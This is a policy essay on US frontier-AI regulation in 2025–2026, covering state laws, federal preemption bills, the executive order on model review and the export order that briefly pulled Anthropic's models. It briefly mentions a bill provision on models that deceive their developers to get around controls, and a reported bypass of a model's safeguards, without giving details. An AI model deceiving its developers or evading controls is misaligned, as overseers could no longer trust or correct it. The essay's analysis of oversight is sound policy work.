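In May 2024, Colorado passed an AI law that dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe. It covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. The law would have required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the effects of each system and tell people when AI was involved.

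Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026. Businesses complained about the cost, and legislators meeting in August 2025 could agree only to postpone it until 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the following month the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps notices, explanations for people who receive an unfavourable decision, and a way to request human review.

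The original act therefore never took effect, and companies that completed impact assessments early had prepared for duties that no longer exist. As with the EU's AI Act, businesses that waited avoided that expense. As a result, companies may take future Colorado deadlines less seriously.

### Attempts to displace state law

Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws before they had federal rules to offer as a replacement. In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any rule that limited AI models or automated decisions, but would have spared laws that helped AI. Senators tied it to federal broadband money so that it could pass by simple majority, and its supporters then offered to shorten it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted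 99 to 1 to remove it.

The White House then tried to put the ban into the annual defence bill, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, is a party to the dispute. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to defence bills because Congress passes one every year, but this attempt failed too.

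President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. A president can't cancel a state law, so the government has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress hasn't passed a statute on frontier AI that state laws could conflict with.

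Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* called Colorado the test case. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit in April, arguing that Colorado's act would push companies into discrimination because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. That argument is hard to apply to SB 53, which does not address discrimination. The order probably had more effect as a threat, since Colorado's legislators rewrote their act before a court ruled on it. They had been trying to narrow the act since 2025, though, so they might have done the same without the lawsuit.

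In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national AI law. According to CSIS, the brief document called for light regulation and for overriding existing and future state AI laws. The administration's view of risk began to change the next month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. States continued legislating during this period.

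### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat willing to sponsor a bill that displaced state AI laws. Trahan agreed after the Mythos announcement. In early June they released a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has 45 sections, including some on schools, layoffs and research funding.

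The draft's rules for frontier developers came largely from the states. Bullock found parts copied almost word for word from SB 53. The draft also adopted California's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for incident reports and its annual procedure for updating definitions. It left out the New York and Illinois requirement that large developers file current ownership information.

The draft's main addition was a system of federally licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations. Every six months, a large developer would have to hire one to check its compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, would license the auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest, with $100 million a year in funding. This would address the weakness in Illinois's scheme, but Bullock noticed that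 a developer could hire a proper auditor, hand over every record and then do nothing about the findings.

In return, the draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. General laws and rules about how people use AI would have remained in force. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the state frontier laws would also remain, whereas Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" all three. Her office also expected the draft to displace California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on AI-generated content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

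The uncertainty comes from the word "development". A chatbot law that requires an on-screen warning deals with use, but one that requires a company to retrain a model so that it stops encouraging self-harm could count as regulating development. No earlier federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so companies would have learned its meaning from years of lawsuits. Critics told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

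### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its three levels of duties:

1. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
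2. A company with over $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also publish and follow a framework and undergo a yearly audit.
3. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also let a licensed auditor assess it continuously, with access to unredacted records.

The federal bill counts AI spending, so it would cover well-funded laboratories with few sales, which California's SB 53 doesn't treat as large developers. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. The federal bill would not cover a company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending, which SB 53 covers.

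The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws in several places than the June draft was. It restores two provisions the draft had left out, the requirement that a catastrophe result from a single incident and the inclusion of cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The bill also requires an annual compliance audit for large developers, as Illinois does, and lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. If it did, a framework like xAI's might no longer be enough.

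The bill also revives, in another form, the idea behind SB 1047's shutdown requirement. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend or restrict the model.

- A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
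- The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.
- Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so deliberately is a crime.

No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. This would have ruled out ad hoc measures like the June 2026 use of export controls against Anthropic's models, if the government was acting against an imminent catastrophic risk. But the power covers only emergencies, so a company whose inadequate precautions create no immediate danger could still ignore its auditor.

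The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft. It bars states from placing new substantive duties on developers in three areas the bill covers: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Laws protecting minors, and rules for people and organisations that use AI, would remain. The June clause would have expired after three years, but the summary includes no such limit for this one.

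The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), while senators worked on their own version. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected them to introduce it within days. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed over how far it should go. The Senate draft combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

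In November the House sponsors of frontier bills moved toward stricter rules. On the 19th, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), meaning that states could adopt stronger protections. Maloy also wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, so state authority has some Republican support.

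Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act. In the new version, evaluators would work inside the largest laboratories, and developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents. If a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately, the government could order specific corrections or pause the model, giving auditors' findings the force they lacked in the June draft. Trahan did not say in her article whether the new version would still displace the state laws.

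### What the midterms change

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats may hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and up to 261 House seats in the new Congress. Hashim expected a stronger bill than the July version of the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first months of 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption of state law.

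That timetable looks optimistic. The 2022 privacy bill also had bipartisan support, but the dispute over preemption stopped it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will also have to reintroduce it in January under new committee chairs.

Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president also keeps his veto. To override it, Democrats would need about 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The Senate's 99–1 vote on the moratorium is a poor guide to whether they could get those votes, because rejecting a ban on state rules is much easier for a Republican than defying Trump over new federal rules. Hashim thought Trump might sign a bill anyway, because voters now care more about AI and companies have softened their opposition.

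A veto could stop the federal auditors, the emergency orders and the larger budget for CAISI, but it would leave the state laws in force. Democrats therefore have less reason to accept a weak national law on AI than they had on privacy. Many states had no privacy law, whereas SB 53 covers the same few companies wherever their customers live, so its benefits already reach the whole country. The administration can get the preemption it has sought since 2025 only by accepting some federal rules in exchange.

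### One national rule or many state ones

The usual argument for a single national law is that complying with many state laws is expensive. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute called a patchwork of rules costly and confusing in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for a federal framework. This argument is weak for frontier AI so far, because three state laws have nearly the same content and complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one. A company can do so by reporting incidents within the shortest deadline and paying for one audit a year. The cost could grow if states start to require different tests or safeguards.

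A stronger argument is that a model can't be different in each state. Facebook could restrict its use of data for Californians alone, but a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere. If a state required changes to training, it would in effect set policy for people who can't vote there. This matters more as states get closer to deciding which models a company may build.

The best argument for federal law is that judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires scientists with security clearances, and the federal government has many more of them than the state governments of Illinois or California. Bullock added that it takes years to build a capable regulator, so Congress should start before it needs one. But Congress could do this without displacing any state law, as the SAFE AI outline would. Preemption entered the other bills mainly because their Republican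 sponsors wanted it.

Defenders of state laws can point out that state legislatures first tried almost every duty in the federal bills. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Illinois could not have required audits, and Congress would have had less to copy. States also revise their laws faster than Congress does. California will soon certify independent evaluators, and New York's governor wants to strengthen the RAISE Act, according to Trahan. A federal ceiling would end such revisions in the areas it covered, and Congress might not return to the subject for decades.

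Trahan also argued that SB 53 has not driven AI companies out of California. This is true, but the law is less than a year old and requires little that they weren't already doing, so their staying doesn't show how they would react to a stricter law.

A more serious reason to keep state laws is that a federal agency may not want to enforce its own rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would have held the main powers under both of Obernolte and Trahan's texts, and Bullock noted that he has generally been sceptical about AI safety. If Congress displaced the state laws and the Commerce Department then neglected the federal one, developers would face weaker rules in practice than they do now. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general sue for penalties, but they could not write missing rules or license auditors.

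Bullock's solution was one-to-one preemption, in which a federal law displaces only the state rules it replaces with its own. Bullock considered this exchange reasonable, but thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written. The text of the July bill comes close to this solution, but it would still replace state rules already in force with federal ones that depend on regulations not yet written. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write those regulations, which the bill's framework standards and auditor licences require. Congress could reduce the risk by letting each state rule lapse only once the matching federal rule applies.

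## Federal oversight of frontier AI without a statute, 2026

While federal bills on frontier AI were in committee, the Trump administration began reviewing new models on its own authority. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 had alarmed officials, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models.

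### The order of 2 June

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to design a review of new models.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, assesses the model's hacking ability against classified benchmarks. Its director decides after consulting other officials.
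3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part. The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that a draft had allowed 90 days of access and that critics feared voluntary review would become licensing. The president gave up little by ruling out licensing in the order, since he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without relying on an existing statute, as Just Security, another legal website, pointed out.

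OpenAI promised to comply within days, and Anthropic called the order an important step. Lawfare attributed this partly to the framework's terms not existing yet, which gave cooperative companies a chance to influence them. Another reason, according to lawyers at the firm Skadden, is that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner, even though it faces no penalty (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

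### What the agencies delivered

Agencies had until 2 July to strengthen the government's defences and form a clearinghouse where officials and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws. Anthropic promised on 30 June to take part in it. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically asked for any in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

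The White House announced that it had finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). People briefed on the text told reporters that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities that bring a model within its scope (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. By then the large companies had read it, while developers of open models had mostly been left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

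The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could still share their models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models with the developers' consent. The White House is not known to have published the framework since.

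Leaving out open models spares small developers some work, but it exempts the releases for which early review matters most. If testers find a danger after release, a company can switch off a closed model but cannot recall open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA for both setting the threshold and deciding which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency able to catch a mistake. It proposed that research centres under contract to the Defense Department check the assessments, since these centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also recommended that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners, because none exist.

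### From 9 June to 1 July

The government tested its power over a frontier model seven weeks before the framework was ready. The main dates come from two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

- Tuesday 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it for cyber defence.
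- Friday 12 June: At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which had acted after the government learned of a reported way around Fable's safeguards. No foreign national could use either model without a licence, wherever they lived, and this included Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
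- Monday 15 June: Talks between Anthropic and the administration ended without a result, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. The White House adviser David Sacks had signalled that the administration wanted the problem fixed and the control lifted as soon as possible, InfoQ (2026) reported.
- Tuesday 16 June: Bloomberg published the letter, which the government had kept secret.
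- Tuesday 23 June: Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026).
- Friday 26 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos again. Fable stayed off.
- Tuesday 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.
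- Wednesday 1 July: Fable returned worldwide.

### An export order addressed to one company

The 12 June order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department uses such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to certain customers in China. Before this order, it had never used one so broadly.

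Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal provisions that Lutnick's letter cited. The first, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's fear a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

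The weakest point was the assumption that using a model over the internet is an export. The rules do treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a Fable user only types a request and reads the answer, and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cited the department's 2016 explanation that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Companies had also received three official opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown added that a bill now in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which it would hardly need if it already had that power.

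The government's best reply is that access can leak some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to the Harvard essay, the government's argument is unlikely to persuade a court. Engineers can similarly work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

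A judge would have to settle the question without deferring to the department, because *Loper Bright* ended that deference in 2024. No ruling on Legion's suit is known. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit began, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### Notice, appeal and the terms of the reversal

The letter took effect immediately, without notice to Anthropic, and did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It mainly objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry.

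Export regulations let a company appeal to an under secretary of commerce, who in this case would have had to review a letter signed by the head of the same department. Going to court is also harder than usual, because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally rely on to challenge an agency. A plaintiff therefore has to show that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion argued, or violated the Constitution. Negotiation was the only remedy likely to work within weeks.

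In return for the reversal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also added a safeguard against the reported technique. It promised government testers earlier access to powerful models, help from its engineers and a share of its computing power.

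These terms resemble a consent order, but the FTC publishes its privacy orders, invites comments and usually sets an end date. The public learned of the 30 June terms from the company and the press, and the terms also cover future models.

OpenAI faced the same pressure but received no order. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Because OpenAI had officially agreed to the limited release, it had nothing to appeal. Tim Wu describes this method in his account of agency threats. Such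 a threat is more credible when the government has carried one out against a competitor two weeks earlier.

### Power without a procedure

People who think existing law is enough can point to the speed of the June action. Although there was no AI statute and no agency could recall a model the way regulators can recall a car, the government got a model off the market within hours. It also secured stronger safeguards within 18 days and promises about future models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats and one of the administration's harshest critics, accepted that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

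The action worked partly by accident. Export law restricts access by foreigners, and Fable became unavailable in the United States only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has since told developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A company with such controls could obey a similar order and still serve every American, so the order would do little against domestic misuse.

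The abruptness harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Customers lost a product overnight, Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access to their own work, and organisations using Mythos to find and repair flaws had to stop for two weeks. European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and saw a reason to depend less on American AI.

The secrecy also left other companies uncertain. Just Security noted that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling the company out. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)), but this gave competitors no rule to follow. The Center for American Progress worried that a president could secretly let one political party use a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

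Such criticism also came from outside the president's opposition. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as involuntary preapproval. That fairly describes what Anthropic and OpenAI experienced in June, although two cases in one month are too few to establish a system. The government could stop a model quickly, but it could not tell the next developer how to avoid the same treatment.

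### How far AI could move during a wait

AI is developing so quickly that delay does more harm than it did in earlier cases. The research group METR measures this speed by time horizon, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, testers record how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then estimate how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

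METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held for t months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6). The last column of the table assumes that each doubling takes twice as long, which reduces every factor to its square root.

| Wait | Length | Doublings | Growth at METR's pace | Growth at half that pace |
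|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the Commerce Department to write rules under the FRONTIER Act | 6 months | 1.7 | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| Yearly update of a legal definition | 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| EU postponement for AI in sensitive uses | 16 months | 4.4 | 22-fold | 5-fold |
| One Congress | 24 months | 6.7 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| Preemption clause in the June draft bill | 36 months | 10 | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |

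This illustrates what delay could mean and is not a forecast. Exponential trends can slow when money, chips or electricity run short, and they can also speed up. The gap between the two growth columns shows how much the results depend on one estimate. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and a model's danger does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

The longer waits also exceed what METR can measure. Public models have reached up to 27 hours on its new tasks. A 100-fold increase would mean jobs of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and a 1,000-fold increase would mean more than 13 years. Testers can't finish timing people on such jobs before the models change again.

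Even the entries in the slow column are fast by the standards of lawmaking. The guidance on driverless cars stood unchanged for more than seven years, and the ePrivacy Regulation was pending for eight.

### Thresholds that stand still

Fixed numbers are the part of a statute most likely to go out of date. The state laws on frontier AI apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, a dangerous ability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in three years, and the laws would not cover a new model trained with that amount.

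The same threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, including some that are years behind the best. Regulators would then spend their time on ordinary products while missing small, efficient models.

A revenue threshold, such as California's $500 million, goes out of date more slowly. It is meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance, and it does that reasonably well even when the technology changes. But it was not designed to measure danger, and the FRONTIER Act's test of AI spending would cover some capable laboratories that a revenue threshold misses.

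Thresholds based on tested ability would avoid both problems if the tests were good. The NSA can revise its benchmarks without asking Congress, so it can update its threshold as needed. The reported "state-of-the-art" requirement has a different problem. A model as good at hacking as Mythos was in June 2026 may no longer count as state of the art a year later, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal.

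A developer also needs to know in advance whether a threshold applies. An article on Tech Policy Press suggested that officials could keep their detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or ability, and update it as models change. Developers would then know whether to expect a review, without attackers learning what the testers look for.

### Legislating now or later

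The strongest reason to legislate early is that a capable regulator takes years to build, as Bullock points out. The order relies on money that Congress appropriated for other work. The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary review would leave gaps if a major developer stayed out, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. A statute could provide a budget and require access. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the government's classified benchmark, which can measure when a model becomes dangerous, already provides the foundation for compulsory review.

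The events of June provide a second argument. Just Security warned that, unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic, as a recipient, reached a similar conclusion. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but that doesn't make its request unreasonable.

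Timing strengthens the argument for starting early. If a bill passed in March 2027 and gave the Commerce Department six months to write rules, the rules would arrive about nine months from now. At the pace METR estimates, AI time horizons would have grown roughly sixfold by then. If the same bill passed in the last days of the next Congress, time horizons would have grown nearly 400-fold before the rules arrived.

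Advocates of lighter or later rules can use the same arithmetic, because a detailed law written in 2027 would become outdated just as quickly. Wu made a general version of this point about new industries, and the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules because it lacked technical standards. American lawmakers would face a similar gap, which a statute passed in June could not have filled. Anthropic wrote that month that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a failure of a model's safeguards is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

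Light rules may also preserve competition. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the order for rejecting compulsory licensing. But Kristian Stout, the center's innovation director, warned that secret benchmarks and federal decisions could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies. Large developers can more easily hire staff with security clearances and absorb a month's delay than start-ups can. Uneven access to the secret framework suggests that Stout was right to worry.

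Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different parts of a law. The case for waiting is much stronger for technical requirements than for procedure, staff and money. Benchmarks and thresholds may be out of date within months, but lawmakers don't need to know what models will do in 2029 to answer older questions: who can demand access to a model, who can stop its release, what evidence either step requires and where the developer can appeal. The June episode was troubling mainly because nobody had answered these questions.

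### Laws that allow for change

Under delegated rule-making, Congress sets the duty and the purpose, and an agency writes and revises the numbers. *Loper Bright* makes this approach more valuable because it left clear grants of discretion from Congress intact. The agency must also use its power. At the pace METR reports, yearly reviews would allow a tenfold change between revisions, so a statute could require reviews every three months and let the agency act sooner after a serious incident.

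An agency may do nothing, as happened with the guidance on driverless cars, or its leaders may oppose the rules. Congress could guard against this by writing a default into the statute. For example, if the agency missed a deadline, a standard proposed by independent scientists would apply until the agency acted.

Sunset clauses guard against a bad rule becoming permanent, but their effect depends on what expires. The EU's sunset clause on scanning messages gave opponents of scanning leverage, and a sunset on safety duties would do the same for developers that wanted no rules. A sunset on preemption would favour the states, which would regain their power to legislate if Congress failed to act. At the current pace, three years is a long time for that clause. Congress could instead make preemption lapse whenever the federal rules went a year without an update.

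Emergency powers need the most careful limits, because officials will use them when they are least certain. The FRONTIER Act would allow temporary orders with written findings, deadlines and a hearing, none of which Anthropic received in June. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whichever law the government invokes. These safeguards would also cover restrictions under export law, which limits on a new emergency power alone might not reach.

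The override is the least reliable of these safeguards. Since *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. If every order expired after a few weeks unless a judge extended it, the burden would be on the government instead.

If the government explains a flaw while the model is still in use, it tells attackers where to look. Instead, a judge could examine the evidence in private, and the government could publish its reasons after the developer had fixed the flaw. In Anthropic's case, the public would have waited 18 days for an explanation.
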